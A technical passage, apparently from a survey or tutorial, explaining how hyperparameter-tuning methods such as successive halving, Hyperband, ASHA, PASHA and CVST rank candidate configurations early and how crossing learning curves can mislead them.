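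Shortlisting after one epoch can work partly because many of the configurations failed badly. The search included learning rates from 0.00001 to 10, and on three tasks, about 80% of configurations did worse than always predicting the most common class. One epoch is enough to reject most of these. On every task, some of the configurations that were best after 100 epochs were also among the best after one, and the method needs only one of them in its shortlist of three. Choosing a shortlist from 200 well-tuned candidates would be harder.

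Comparing configurations after one epoch may also favour small batches, because a network takes eight times as many steps per epoch with batches of 8 examples as with batches of 64. For a language model that reads its data only once, one epoch is the entire run, so the result is not evidence about stopping such a run early.

*Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) reports that a statistical model predicted final accuracy from the hyperparameters and five epochs of measurements, including the size and direction of weight updates. Its R², the share of the variation in final accuracy that the predictions explain, was 0.92 to 0.99 in six domains. But when a sweep contains many failed runs, much of that variation is the gap between failed and successful runs, so a high R² doesn't show that the model can tell the best run from the second best.

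Ranking candidates partway through training is safest when they differ widely, several of them are good, and all have similar schedules and take similar numbers of steps. It is riskiest when the candidates perform similarly and differ in learning rate, warm-up or regulariser, because these settings directly affect how much of a run's progress comes early and how much comes late.

### Making short runs comparable

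The most direct remedy is to give each short run its own complete learning-rate schedule, with warm-up and decay scaled to the run's length, but this requires a separate run for every length.

It takes less compute to keep the learning rate constant after warm-up and add a brief decay whenever a comparison is due. The decay runs on a copy of the model, while the original continues at the constant rate. Topollai and Choromanska did this at 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps, with a decay of 5,000 steps each time. For one configuration, that takes 153,000 steps, compared with 273,000 for five separate runs.

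In their results, the best warm-up before the brief decay was still the best after it in 22 of 30 comparisons, and 91% of pairs kept their order. Where the best warm-up changed, the new one was longer, and choosing before the decay raised the final loss by at most 0.009. These comparisons used one random seed. They also held the peak rate fixed, so they don't test whether a decay changes the order of different peak rates, as it does in the noisy quadratic.

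Averaging the weights over recent steps reduces noise much as decaying the learning rate does, but without a separate training branch. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) used averaged weights to estimate the best learning rate every 10 billion tokens. It fitted a power law to the estimates between 255 billion and 502 billion tokens and extrapolated to 10 trillion. The power law fit well within that range (R² = 0.95), but the target is about 20 times the largest measured token count, and the curvature that Yang and colleagues found could make the predicted rate too low.

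A brief decay doesn't remove the dependence on run length either, because the best constant learning rate also falls as training gets longer. *WSqD* (2026) proposes a schedule that doesn't require choosing the run length in advance, and one of its baselines is a constant-then-decay schedule with the peak rate retuned for each extension.

The remaining step is to tune at several lengths and extrapolate. When Bjorck and colleagues fitted their power law at 25, 50 and 100 billion tokens, its predictions of the best learning rate for a 50-million-parameter model at 200 to 800 billion tokens were off by 10–15%. The best rate at 100 billion tokens would have been more than 3.5 times too large for a run of 800 billion. For large models, they suggest tuning at one length and rescaling the rate with the exponent β = 0.32, much as one rescales a bandwidth tuned on a subsample. *The Best Optimizer Depends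 on Batch Size* (2026) applies this exponent to runs of 1 to 24 tokens per parameter but notes that it has not shown its overall scaling rule to be the best for such runs.

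## Successive halving and Hyperband, which drop configurations early

Successive halving compares candidates at several training sizes instead of picking a winner from one subsample. It drops the worst candidates on a small subsample and the next worst on a larger one, so only those that remain are trained on the full dataset. Karnin and colleagues proposed the method in 2013 for choosing among options with noisy payoffs, and Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015) adapted it to tuning in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*.

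### How successive halving works

The method allocates a limited resource, here training examples, among configurations. The user sets a smallest training size r, a largest training size R and a reduction factor η, and the method then proceeds as follows.

1. Train every configuration on r examples and measure its error on validation data.
2. Keep the best 1/η of the configurations and drop the rest for good.
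3. Multiply the number of examples by η and train the survivors on the larger sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the survivors have trained on R examples, then return the best.

Jamieson and Talwalkar halve the number of configurations in each round, while many later versions keep a third (η = 3). The table shows successive halving on 81 configurations with η = 3, r = 100 and R = 8,100. The last column gives configuration A's lead over configuration B in the running example, where their learning curves cross at 900 examples.

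| Training examples | Configurations trained | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81 | 0.200 |
| 300 | 27 | 0.073 |
| 900 | 9 | 0 |
| 2,700 | 3 | −0.042 |
| 8,100 | 1 | −0.067 |

Every round uses 8,100 examples in total, because the number of configurations falls as fast as the training size rises. The five rounds therefore cost as much as training five configurations on the full data, about a sixteenth of the cost of training all 81. If training time grows with the square of the number of examples, the saving is 54-fold. (With training steps as the resource, survivors can continue from a checkpoint. With examples, most learners have to start again.)

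If A and B are the only candidates, a first cut at 100 or 300 examples drops B, even though B has a large lead at 8,100, and the regret is 0.067. At 900 they tie, so noise determines which one is kept. Only a first cut above 900 reliably keeps B.

In a pool of 81 configurations, B must rank in the top 27 at 100 examples, where its error is 0.500, and in the top nine at 300 examples, where its error is 0.331. It may survive both cuts if most of the others are worse, but the first cut eliminates B if the pool contains 27 variants of A.

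### When two configurations can safely be told apart

Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018), in *Hyperband*, explain when an early comparison is safe by drawing an envelope around each learning curve. The envelope γ(n) is a limit on how far any configuration's error at size n can be from its own final error:

|e_i(n) − e_i(N)| ≤ γ(n) for every configuration i.

The envelope γ(n) bounds how far a configuration's error at training size n can be from its final error, and it never widens as n grows. Suppose the final errors of two configurations differ by Δ. Once γ(n) < Δ/2, the worse configuration's error is above the midpoint between the two final errors and the better one's is below it, so their order is the final order. Telling two configurations apart therefore takes more data if the envelope is wide or if their final errors are close.

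For A and B, Δ is 0.067, so the condition requires each error to be within 0.033 of its value at 8,100 examples. A meets this requirement at about 510 examples and B at about 2,650. The order is already correct from 900 examples onwards, because both errors approach their final values from above. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since it has to allow for errors above or below their final values.

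Nobody knows the envelope in advance, because computing it requires the final errors, and the method is meant to avoid training every configuration on the full data. B's errors of 0.500 and 0.331 at the first two sizes are consistent with both a curve that levels off at 0.25 and one that falls to 0.10. Jamieson and Talwalkar conclude that without further assumptions, no method can confirm or rule out that a configuration is the best. Successive halving does not take assumed convergence rates as an input, unlike some earlier methods, which are only as good as that assumption.

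It still comes with a guarantee, which depends on the unknown envelope. With 64 configurations left, the method drops the best one only if at least 32 others beat it, and at least one of those 32 must rank 33rd or lower at full size. Such a configuration is usually far from the best, so a small sample is enough to separate them. The hard comparisons, between configurations with similar final errors, come later, when few remain and each gets more data. With K configurations ranked from best to worst at full size, and Δ_i the gap between the i-th and the best, Jamieson and Talwalkar prove that successive halving finds the best one if its total budget exceeds

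2·⌈log₂ K⌉ · max over i ≥ 2 of i·(1 + γ⁻¹(Δ_i/2)),

where γ⁻¹(x) is the smallest training size at which the envelope is no wider than x.

Splitting the budget equally among all K configurations may require a total of K times the largest γ⁻¹, which belongs to the best configuration's closest rival. In the paper's example, where the final errors are evenly spaced and the envelope shrinks roughly like 1/n, the ratio of successive halving's budget to the equal split's is about 4K·log₂K to K². With 1,000 configurations, successive halving needs about a twenty-fifth of the budget.

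However, the theorem uses one envelope for the whole pool, so a single configuration that improves late widens the envelope for all of them. For A and B alone, the theorem's sufficient budget is about 5,300 examples each, nearly six times the size at which their learning curves cross.

For smaller budgets, a fallback bound limits the regret of successive halving to 2·⌈log₂ K⌉·γ(m), where m is the number of examples per configuration in the first round. An equal split of a budget T has the bound 2·γ(T/K). With 64 configurations, the two bounds are 12·γ(T/384) and 2·γ(T/64). Jamieson and Talwalkar conclude that successive halving can't do much worse than an equal split. That is fair when the envelope tightens quickly, but if some configurations improve late, γ(T/384) can be so large that the bound allows almost any regret.

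### Hyperband

For a fixed budget, successive halving can start with many configurations on tiny samples or with a few on larger ones. The right balance depends on the envelope, so Hyperband tries several balances in turn. Each run of successive halving is called a bracket, and the brackets differ in how early they start dropping configurations.

With R now counted in units of the resource, Hyperband computes s_max = ⌊log_η R⌋ and gives each bracket a budget of about (s_max + 1)·R. Then, for s = s_max, s_max − 1, …, 0, it

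- draws ⌈(s_max + 1)·η^s/(s + 1)⌉ new configurations at random,
- runs successive halving on them, starting at R/η^s units each.

Hyperband returns the configuration with the lowest validation error seen in any bracket. For R = 81 and η = 3, there are five brackets. The table shows how many configurations each bracket trains at each level.

| Resource per configuration | s = 4 | s = 3 | s = 2 | s = 1 | s = 0 |
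|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | | | | |
| 3 | 27 | 34 | | | |
| 9 | 9 | 11 | 15 | | |
| 27 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 | |
| 81 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Total resource | 405 | 363 | 351 | 378 | 405 |

The paper's worked example starts the three middle brackets with 27, 9 and 6 configurations, but the formula gives 34, 15 and 8. The last bracket is ordinary random search, which trains randomly chosen configurations in full.

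If one unit is 100 examples, the brackets start at 100, 300, 900, 2,700 and 8,100 examples. The last two make no cut before A and B have crossed, so neither would drop B for trailing A early on. But every bracket draws new configurations, so if the first bracket draws B and drops it, the later ones don't bring it back. Hyperband only gives other late improvers a chance, and the search space must contain enough of them for one of the last two brackets to draw one.

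Suppose that 99% of the search space behaves like A and 1% is excellent. The excellent configurations lead at every size in one scenario and improve late, like B, in the other. One pass of Hyperband uses 1,902 units, enough to train 23 configurations in full. The table gives the chance of ending with an excellent configuration in each scenario, ignoring noise.

| Method, at about the same cost | Excellent ones lead throughout | Excellent ones improve late |
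|---|---|---|
| Random search, 23 full runs | 21% | 21% |
| Most aggressive bracket, four times | 96% | 0% |
| Hyperband, once | 76% | 17% |

Hyperband is never the best of the three here, but it is the only one that does reasonably well in both columns. In the late-improver scenario, the first two brackets contribute nothing. The middle bracket keeps five of its 15 configurations, picked at random because of the tie. Adding the 13 in the cautious brackets gives 18 useful draws, compared with 23 for random search. Spreading the budget across brackets hurts more in the other column, where the aggressive bracket alone would have raised the chance from 76% to 96%.

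Li and colleagues prove that Hyperband needs a budget only logarithmic factors larger than that of successive halving run with the best starting size, even though Hyperband doesn't know that size. But this guarantee is relative to successive halving, which has to train nearly every configuration on nearly all the data if errors settle slowly. In that case, so does Hyperband. Li and colleagues list as an open problem the case where configurations that converge much more slowly turn out to be the best models. They suggest adjusting the resources so that the comparison is fair when configurations are dropped, but don't say how.

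In most of Li and colleagues' experiments, Hyperband's less aggressive brackets turned out to be unnecessary. The most aggressive bracket, repeated on its own, beat Hyperband in all but two cases. The comparison on 117 datasets, described below, didn't test that bracket separately, and in a small test on handwritten digits, the bracket that started at three epochs did best, with Hyperband close behind. Li and colleagues remark that in hindsight they should have run only the most aggressive bracket, but nobody could have known that beforehand. They consider aggressive dropping generally safe for neural networks. However, they drew configurations at random from wide search spaces, so many were probably poor enough to reject after very little training. The results are therefore weaker evidence about comparisons between well-tuned configurations.

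### Experiments with data subsets

Two of Li and colleagues' experiments limited the number of training examples each configuration received. The first searched over 15 classifiers, 18 preprocessing methods and their settings, with 110 hyperparameters in all, on 117 classification datasets. Each search method had one hour per dataset, and a single configuration could run for at most six minutes. The smallest subsample was 1/9 of the training data, or 1/27 on the largest datasets.

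Hyperband ranked better than random search on test error, but Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose what to try next, ranked better still. Random search given twice the time ranked best. But nearly all average test errors were within half a percentage point of random search's.

This is weak evidence about crossings, because subsampling saved hardly any time. Many of the datasets took only seconds to train on, and most of that time went to start-up. On the 21 datasets where cutting the data to an eighth made training at least three times faster, Hyperband ranked first, just ahead of random search given twice the time. The experiment also showed that a configuration could do well on a subsample and then crash on the full data, because some methods need memory that grows with the square of the number of examples.

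The second experiment suited subsampling much better. It tuned a kernel classifier on 40,000 small photographs, and training time grew with the square of the number of examples. The most aggressive bracket started with 256 configurations, each trained on about 160 images, or 0.4% of the data. It found a good configuration in about 20 minutes, by which time the competing methods had evaluated only three. On average, those methods had not matched its error rate after 12 hours. Li and colleagues reported a 30-fold speed-up over Bayesian optimisation and a 70-fold speed-up over random search. The aggressive bracket alone was slightly faster than Hyperband and reached the same error. Dropping configurations after training on 0.4% of the data therefore did no visible harm, although nobody trained all the dropped configurations in full to check whether one was better.

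How the hyperparameters are defined also matters here. Li and colleagues scaled the penalty so that its balance with the average squared error stayed constant as the subsample grew. This helps each configuration's error settle, but as the ridge example showed, it doesn't guarantee that the best penalty on a subsample is also the best on the full data. For random forests, they recommend tuning the minimum leaf size instead of the maximum depth because its best value depends less on the amount of data, though the best leaf size for a smooth curve still grows with n.

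### Asynchronous halving

Successive halving can't drop any configurations until all those in the round have finished, so one slow run leaves the other machines idle. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) presents an asynchronous version, ASHA. Whenever a machine becomes free, ASHA promotes a configuration that ranks in the top 1/η of those that have finished its level so far. If there is none, it starts a new random configuration at the lowest level.

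Some early promotions are mistakes, because better configurations arrive later. Li and colleagues estimate roughly √K such mistakes among K configurations at the first level. With 10,000 configurations and η = 3, that is about 100 mistakes, when 3,333 configurations should be promoted. A mistaken promotion wastes some computation but doesn't eliminate any configuration. One that isn't promoted at first can still be promoted later if enough worse configurations join its level.

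That offers little protection against crossings, because configurations are still compared at the same small size. If most newcomers resemble A, B never reaches the top third. ASHA's advantage is speed on many machines. The survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that in practice ASHA often does much better than synchronous successive halving or Hyperband.

### A later start, a gentler cut and a tolerance

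A user who suspects that learning curves cross can also make successive halving itself safer, most simply by raising the minimum resource. With 81 configurations, η = 3 and a full size of 8,100 examples, the compute required relative to a first cut at 100 examples is as follows.

| First cut at | Relative cost |
|---|---|
| 100 examples | 1 |
| 300 | 2.4 |
| 900 | 5.4 |
| 2,700 | 10.8 |
| 8,100 (no early cut) | 16.2 |

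Starting at 2,700 to keep B from being dropped takes two thirds of the computation needed to train every configuration in full. With a fixed budget, a larger starting size means starting with fewer configurations, as in Hyperband's conservative brackets. CVST has a similar safeguard, a "safety zone" of early steps in which it doesn't drop configurations for performing poorly.

The right minimum is hard to guess. *PASHA* (Bohdal, Balles et al., 2022) cites a search for network architectures that lost no accuracy with 10% of the data but lost 2.6% with 2%. It also cites a finding that, for the same number of training steps, training on more examples for fewer epochs gives more consistent rankings than the reverse.

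A second option is to keep more configurations until the training size is larger. Lowering η from 3 to 2 barely changes this. Each cut drops fewer configurations, but the training size also grows more slowly, so there are more cuts on the way to any given size. With either value, only about a ninth of the pool reaches 900 examples. To raise that share, the method has to keep more than 1/η of the configurations at each cut. If it keeps half of them but still triples the training size, B has to rank in the top 40 at 100 examples and the top 20 at 300, instead of the top 27 and the top nine. The method then uses 2.6 times as much compute in total.

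A third margin keeps every configuration whose error is within a tolerance ε of the last survivor's. This protects late improvers only near a crossing. If A is the last survivor, keeping B requires a tolerance of 0.006 at 800 examples, but 0.073 at 300 and 0.200 at 100. A tolerance of 0.200 at 100 examples would also keep many poor configurations.

PASHA also has a tolerance for near-ties, but with the opposite effect. It is a version of ASHA that starts with a low maximum resource and raises it by a factor of η only while the rankings at the top two levels differ. Noise makes similar configurations swap places repeatedly, so Bohdal and colleagues treat configurations as equal when their scores differ by no more than ε. They estimate ε from pairs that have swapped order and then swapped back. A larger ε makes the ranking look stable sooner, so the search stops earlier. On one image task,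 PASHA with no tolerance reached 200 epochs and was only 1.1 times as fast as ASHA. With the estimated tolerance, it stopped at about 20 epochs on average and was 3.4 times as fast, with similar accuracy.

Stopping a configuration early is safe only if the ranking doesn't change later. Bohdal and colleagues assume that on large datasets, learning curves rarely cross, and that when they do, it is almost always at the very start of training. Their experiments used epochs, not examples, as the resource. The table shows the percent accuracy of the configuration each method chose, and the last column shows PASHA's speed relative to ASHA.

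| Task | ASHA | PASHA | Best after one epoch | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 93.9 | 93.6 | 93.3 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 71.7 | 71.8 | 65.6 | 3.4 |
| ImageNet16-120 (small images) | 45.6 | 45.1 | 41.4 | 3.1 |
| WMT (translation) | 62.7 | 62.0 | 62.4 | 15.5 |
| ImageNet (images) | 75.1 | 73.4 | 63.4 | 1.9 |

The assumption held well enough on these tasks. The largest gap between PASHA and ASHA, 1.7 points on ImageNet, is smaller than the variation between repeats. Choosing after one epoch was nearly as good on two tasks but almost 12 points worse on ImageNet, so checking whether the ranking had settled clearly helped there.

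But the rankings at two levels can agree with each other and still differ from the ranking at full data size. If the resource is training examples and the levels are 100, 300, 900 and so on, A leads B at the first two levels. PASHA would find the ranking stable, stop at 300 examples and choose A.

### Successive halving on learners that cross

Unlike these experiments, the test by Yan and colleagues mentioned at the start controlled how often the learning curves crossed. Using curves from their LCDB 1.1 database, they counted how often the learner in each pair that was ahead at the smallest training size ended up behind. From these counts they chose two groups of five learners, one whose curves rarely cross and one whose curves often do, and ran successive halving on each group across 72 datasets. The first comparison used 16, 30 or 59 examples, and the training size then grew by 12.5%, 25%,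 50% or 100% per round.

The method nearly always found one of the top two learners in the group that rarely crossed, but in the other group it missed both about 80% of the time when it started at 16 examples. Picking one of five learners at random would miss both only 60% of the time. The early ranking was therefore worse than a random choice, because other learners tended to overtake those that were ahead at 16 examples.

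The groups differed less when the runs started at 59 examples, so Yan and colleagues infer that the crossings that mattered came very early. In this test, a modest increase in the minimum resource gave much of the protection against crossings. Such an increase wouldn't work for a pair like the trees and logistic regression on the Patent dataset, which crossed only above 100,000 examples.

To measure regret, Yan and colleagues chose the learner on validation data and took the final errors from separate test data. The appendix shows the regrets as box plots on a logarithmic scale, without averages. Regret was clearly lower in the group that rarely crossed, so the wrong choices in the other group were not just between learners that performed almost equally well.

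## Sequential testing with a safety zone against early elimination

Successive halving can drop a configuration for good after a single bad comparison. A configuration that improves late has a better chance if the method uses the results of several comparisons and allows some early losses. Krueger and colleagues built such a method, CVST (fast cross-validation via sequential testing). It gives every configuration a safety zone, a certain number of steps during which it can't be dropped for losing.

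### Marking each configuration top or flop

CVST divides the N training examples into S equal parts, typically ten. At step s it trains every remaining configuration on the first s parts and tests it on the rest. The training size therefore grows by the same amount each time, from 10% of the data to 20%, 30% and so on. The early steps have small training sets but large test sets, so they measure the errors precisely even though these errors may be far from their full-size values. (The code of the R package, in *R/CV.R*, actually makes S + 1 parts so that the last step still has examples to test on. With 1,000 examples and ten steps, the training sizes are about 90, 180, 270 and so on.)

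Each step then sorts the configurations into tops and flops.

1. Order them by average test error, best first.
2. Test whether the best two differ significantly. If they don't, add the next one and test the whole group again.
3. When adding a configuration makes the difference significant, mark it and everything below it as flops. Those above it are tops.

The tests are paired, so they compare the configurations on each test example separately. For classification, CVST uses Cochran's Q test, which works on a table of right and wrong answers. For regression, it uses the Friedman test, which ranks the configurations on every example. With K configurations remaining, CVST may run K − 1 tests in a step, so each test uses a significance level of 0.05/(K − 1).

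A top is therefore any configuration that isn't clearly worse than the best ones. This gives CVST a tolerance much like the one discussed for successive halving, except that the noise in the data determines its width. Krueger and colleagues also tried unpaired tests, which compare only the overall error rates. Both versions chose configurations that were about equally good, but the paired version was usually faster, by a factor of 26 in one case, because it identified flops sooner.

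A configuration's marks depend on which others are in the pool. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that if the pool is small, a few mediocre configurations may push a good one out of the top group by chance. They recommend a grid dense enough that every good configuration has similar neighbours.

### Wald's test on the record

After a few steps, each configuration has a record such as flop, top, top. CVST judges this record with a sequential test that Abraham Wald published in 1947. An ordinary significance test requires a fixed sample size. *Using Sequential Statistical Tests for Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning* (Buczak, Groll and colleagues, 2021) explains that a sequential test is applied after every observation and leads either to accepting one of two hypotheses or to collecting more data.

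In CVST, one hypothesis is that the configuration is a loser, which comes out top with probability π₀ = 0.5 at each step. The other is that it is a winner, which does so with a higher probability π₁. The test keeps a score, the logarithm of how much likelier the record is for a winner than for a loser:

- a top adds log(π₁/π₀), which is positive,
- a flop adds log((1 − π₁)/(1 − π₀)), which is negative.

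CVST drops the configuration if its score falls to log(β/(1 − α)) or below. The test would declare it a winner at log((1 − β)/α). Here β is roughly the chance of dropping a true winner, and α the chance of accepting a loser as a winner. The defaults are β = 0.1 and α = 0.01.

Krueger and colleagues wanted the test to put off declaring winners for as long as possible, so they set π₁ such that a configuration with nothing but tops reaches the upper threshold only at the last step. That requires S·log(2π₁) = log((1 − β)/α), or

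π₁ = ½·((1 − β)/α)^(1/S).

With the default settings and ten steps, π₁ is 0.784. A top then adds 0.45 to the score and a flop subtracts 0.84, so it takes nearly two tops to make up for one flop. CVST drops a configuration when its score reaches −2.29.

### The safety zone

Suppose a configuration has w tops after s steps. It is out if

0.45·w − 0.84·(s − w) ≤ −2.29, which simplifies to w ≤ 0.651·s − 1.78.

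The right-hand side is the rejection line. It starts below zero, and since nobody can have a negative number of tops, CVST can't drop anything until the line has climbed to zero. Setting w = 0 in the general version gives the point where that happens:

s_safe = log(β/(1 − α)) / log(2 − ((1 − β)/α)^(1/S)).

The numerator is the threshold for dropping a configuration, and the denominator is the score for one flop. With the default α and β, s_safe is 2.73 when S = 10 and 7.9 when S = 20. Only whole steps count, so a configuration can flop in the first two of 10 steps, or the first seven of 20, without being dropped.

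The table follows two configurations through a ten-step run.

| Step | Flop twice, then always top | Flop three times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.84 | −0.84 |
| 2 | −1.68 | −1.68 |
| 3 | −1.23 | −2.52 (dropped) |
| 4 | −0.78 | |
| 10 | 1.92 | |

With these settings, a late improver survives if it joins the top group by the time it has 30% of the data and then stays there. Configuration B from the running example overtakes A at 900 examples, so it is safe in any dataset of 3,000 examples or more. With the original 8,100, it is in little danger because the first step already trains on 810 examples, where A's lead is only 0.005. That is less than one standard error on the 7,290 test examples, so CVST would probably put both in the top group.

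Much of the protection therefore comes from the size of the first step, not from the forgiven losses. On the Patent dataset, trees overtook logistic regression only above 100,000 examples. A first step of a tenth of the data would use 120,000, so trees might already be ahead at the first comparison.

Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 extends the safety zone from 2.7 steps to 5.2, because dropping a configuration then takes stronger evidence. Using fewer steps shortens the zone. With the default α and β, CVST needs at least seven steps, because π₁ would otherwise exceed 1. With exactly seven, a flop at the first step is enough to cross the line.

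### Stopping early and choosing the winner

CVST can stop before the last step. It applies Cochran's Q test to the remaining configurations' marks over the most recent steps, three by default for a ten-step run, and stops if they don't differ significantly. It then ranks the survivors by average error at each of these steps and picks the one with the best mean rank. Using only the latest steps makes sense because they have the largest training sets, and the best setting may have changed since the beginning.

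Krueger and colleagues show one complete CVST run on 1,000 examples of noisy sinc, the artificial dataset on which the best kernel width suddenly drops once there are enough examples to show a fine ripple. The run began with 610 configurations and stopped after four steps with 13 left, having trained on at most 360 examples. Twelve of the 13, including the winner, were flops at the first step, and three of those were flops again at the second. If CVST had dropped every configuration at its first flop, it would have eliminated the one it chose.

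The safety zone only keeps a configuration from being dropped. If the run stops before a late improver has taken the lead, CVST picks another configuration, even though the late improver is still in the pool. The released code can stop a ten-step run as early as step 4. Early stopping is especially likely when few configurations remain. With only two left, three steps can't produce a significant result even if one configuration is rated top and the other flop at every step (the smallest possible p-value is 0.25), so the run ends.

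### The risk after the safety zone

A configuration that has used up its safety zone can still fail through bad luck. Krueger and colleagues calculate this risk for a configuration that loses every step in the zone and then comes out top with a constant probability π at each later step. If r is the number of steps after the zone, the chance of dropping it is at most

1 − Σ Path(i, S)·π^i·(1 − π)^(r − i),

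where Path(i, S) counts the records that contain i tops and never touch the rejection line. For ten steps with the default settings, r is 8. There are 12 such records with five tops, 18 with six, seven with seven and one with eight. This gives the following risks.

| Chance of a top at each later step | Chance of being dropped |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 95% | 6% |
| 90% | 13% |
| 80% | 32% |

Most of this risk arises at step 3. After two flops, a third eliminates the configuration, so one with a 95% chance of coming out top has a 5% chance of being eliminated at that step. If it had flopped only at the first step, its total risk would be about 0.3%. Early flops do not eliminate a configuration while it is in the safety zone, but they still count in its score.

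The bound assumes that, after the safety zone, the configuration's π stays constant and the steps are independent. Neither assumption holds exactly. The steps aren't fully independent because each training set contains all the earlier ones, so a misleading batch of examples at the start affects every later step. Krueger and colleagues compared CVST with a version that reshuffled the data at each step and found no significant difference, which suggests that the overlap does little harm. A constant π is harder to defend. If a configuration's curve is still falling faster than the others' at 30% of the data, its chance of coming out top is still changing, so the bound doesn't apply.

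They also tried a closed sequential test, which must reach a decision within a fixed number of steps. It was considerably faster, but they rejected it because it dropped many more late improvers and gave no control over the length of the safety zone.

### What the margin costs

The price of forgiving early losses depends on how training time grows with the number of examples. If it grows like n^m, training one configuration through the first k of S steps costs

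(1/S)^m + (2/S)^m + … + (k/S)^m

full trainings. The table gives the cost per configuration for ten steps, as a percentage of one training on all the data.

| Steps trained | Cubic time | Quadratic time | Linear time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.9% | 5% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 | 3.6% | 14% | 60% |
| 1 to 5 | 22.5% | 55% | 150% |
| 1 to 6 | 44.1% | 91% | 210% |
| All ten | 303% | 385% | 550% |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 729% | 810% | 900% |

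For a method with cubic training time, such as kernel ridge regression, the two-step zone costs almost nothing. For one with linear time it costs 30% of a full training for every configuration, however hopeless. The actual minimum is a little higher, because a configuration that always loses also has to train at step 3 before CVST can drop it. That takes 3.6% of a full training in the cubic case and 60% in the linear one. So CVST can't be more than about 200 times as fast as ten-fold cross-validation in the cubic case, or 15 times as fast in the linear one. (Learners that can update an existing model instead of starting again would pay less.)

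Extending the safety zone to five steps raises the time spent in it to 22.5% of a full training if training time grows cubically, and to 150% if it grows linearly. If 90% of the configurations lose every step and the rest stay to the end, CVST with the default zone is 22 times as fast as ten-fold cross-validation in the cubic case and eight times as fast in the linear case. With a five-step zone, these figures fall to ten and four. In the cubic case with the default zone, the surviving configurations take up most of the training time, so early stopping matters a great deal for speed.

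Krueger and colleagues give a formula for the largest number of steps that fits a fixed amount of computing time, given the share of configurations likely to be dropped and the share of the run that the safety zone should cover. The user then adjusts β so that the zone covers that share. The result depends on how accurately the user estimates the share of configurations that will be dropped.

### Experiments

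Krueger and colleagues tested CVST with ten steps and the default settings on 15 benchmark datasets, eight for classification and seven for regression. They used two kernel methods on each dataset, searched the same grid of 610 settings every time, and repeated each experiment 50 times with different data splits.

CVST was between 5.5 and 111.7 times as fast as full cross-validation. Its error was statistically no worse in 13 of the 16 classification cases. In regression, its error was worse on all seven datasets, but on four of them the difference was at most about 2%. CVST did clearly worse on the other three (blocks, bumps and doppler), which are artificial signals with very fine detail.

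The table shows these cases and three others for comparison. The last column gives the extra error from a simpler shortcut, cross-validating all 610 settings on 10% of the data. The percentages are approximate because they come from average ratios of squared error (or of error rates for classification).

| Dataset and learner | Speed-up | CVST's extra error over full cross-validation | Extra error of tuning on 10%, over CVST |
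|---|---|---|---|
| blocks, kernel ridge | 81.3 | 31% | 43% |
| blocks, support vector | 39.5 | 13% | 19% |
| bumps, kernel ridge | 86.1 | 28% | 95% |
| bumps, support vector | 37.3 | 50% | 5% |
| doppler, kernel ridge | 92.4 | 31% | 90% |
| doppler, support vector | 41.2 | 7% | 21% |
| ringnorm, kernel logistic | 111.7 | 23% | 108% |
| kin, support vector | 39.9 | 0.4% | 1% |
| banana, support vector | 16.9 | 0% | 11% |

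In their abstract, Krueger and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 120 with "a negligible impact on the accuracy". That description is fair for most of the datasets, but on ringnorm, which had the largest average speed-up in the table, the error was 23% higher than with full cross-validation.

The losses on the three signals fit the earlier account of fine structure. By the time there are enough examples to reveal the detail, CVST may have stopped or dropped the settings that can fit it. More controlled experiments with artificial data show the same effect. In one, with 1,000 examples, the class depended on a noisy sine wave. CVST matched full cross-validation when the data covered up to 50 cycles of the wave and noise was low, but chose worse settings at 100 cycles. At that frequency, a training set of 270 examples (step 3) contains fewer than three per cycle, so the right setting is unlikely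 to join the top group in time. With enough data, up to 5,000 examples, CVST found the right setting for the support vector methods at every frequency and noise level.

In regression, Krueger and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the Friedman test. Squared errors carry more information than right and wrong answers, so the test finds significant differences sooner and marks more configurations as flops. They tried a milder version that records only whether each prediction is unusually far off, then applies Cochran's Q test. It chose better settings on noisy sinc and on the benchmarks, but reduced the speed-up. Their package includes it as an option, off by default.

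#### Tuning on 10% of the data, and random search

CVST beat tuning on 10% of the data in all 30 combinations of dataset and learner, reducing the error by anywhere from less than 1% to half. The comparison somewhat favors CVST, which took longer in 28 of the 30 cases, up to about three times as long. But with cubic training time, three times the computation would only have raised the subsample from 10% to about 15% of the data. In theory, ten-fold cross-validation on a tenth of the data takes 0.7% of the computation of a full training per configuration, close to the 0.9% that CVST uses for its safety zone. CVST does better mainly because it then compares the promising configurations on more data.

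The support vector method on bumps is an exception. Tuning on 10% of the data was only 5% worse than CVST, but CVST was 50% worse than full cross-validation, so CVST still had most of the performance loss caused by tuning on a small subsample.

Krueger and colleagues also compared CVST with a stronger competitor, random search, which trained randomly drawn settings on the full data for the same amount of time. CVST did better in most comparisons, especially in regression, but random search had the lower error in six of the eight classification tasks with support vector machines. On ringnorm, its error was about a third lower. CVST had matched full cross-validation on that task, so dropping good configurations too early didn't cause the gap. A more likely cause is that random search could draw values between the grid points.

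### Who decides how long the zone should be

Li and colleagues, whose Hyperband method tries several starting sizes, raised the main objection to CVST. They argue that its theoretical correctness and practical performance both depend heavily on a safety zone that the user has to define. The formula converts α, β and S into a number of steps but includes nothing about the data or the learners, so it can't be used to predict when the learning curves will stop crossing.

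Krueger and colleagues concede that they know of no test or bound that would indicate the right length for a given dataset and learner. They expect the problem to be less serious in practice because today's datasets are often large. This argument is reasonable when the crossing happens at a fixed training size, as it does for A and B, because adding data then moves the crossing into an earlier step. The argument fails when a larger dataset is also a harder problem, or when the pool contains very flexible models that keep overtaking others as the data grow.

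Mohr and van Rijn (2021), in *Fast and Informative Model Selection using Learning Curve Cross-Validation*, compared the algorithms in scikit-learn, with default settings, on a dataset of phishing websites. Extra trees, a method that averages many partly random decision trees, was the worst at 1,000 examples or fewer and the best at 10,000. A ten-step run of CVST on 10,000 examples would start at 1,000, with extra trees in last place. CVST would keep extra trees only if it reached the top group by 3,000 examples.

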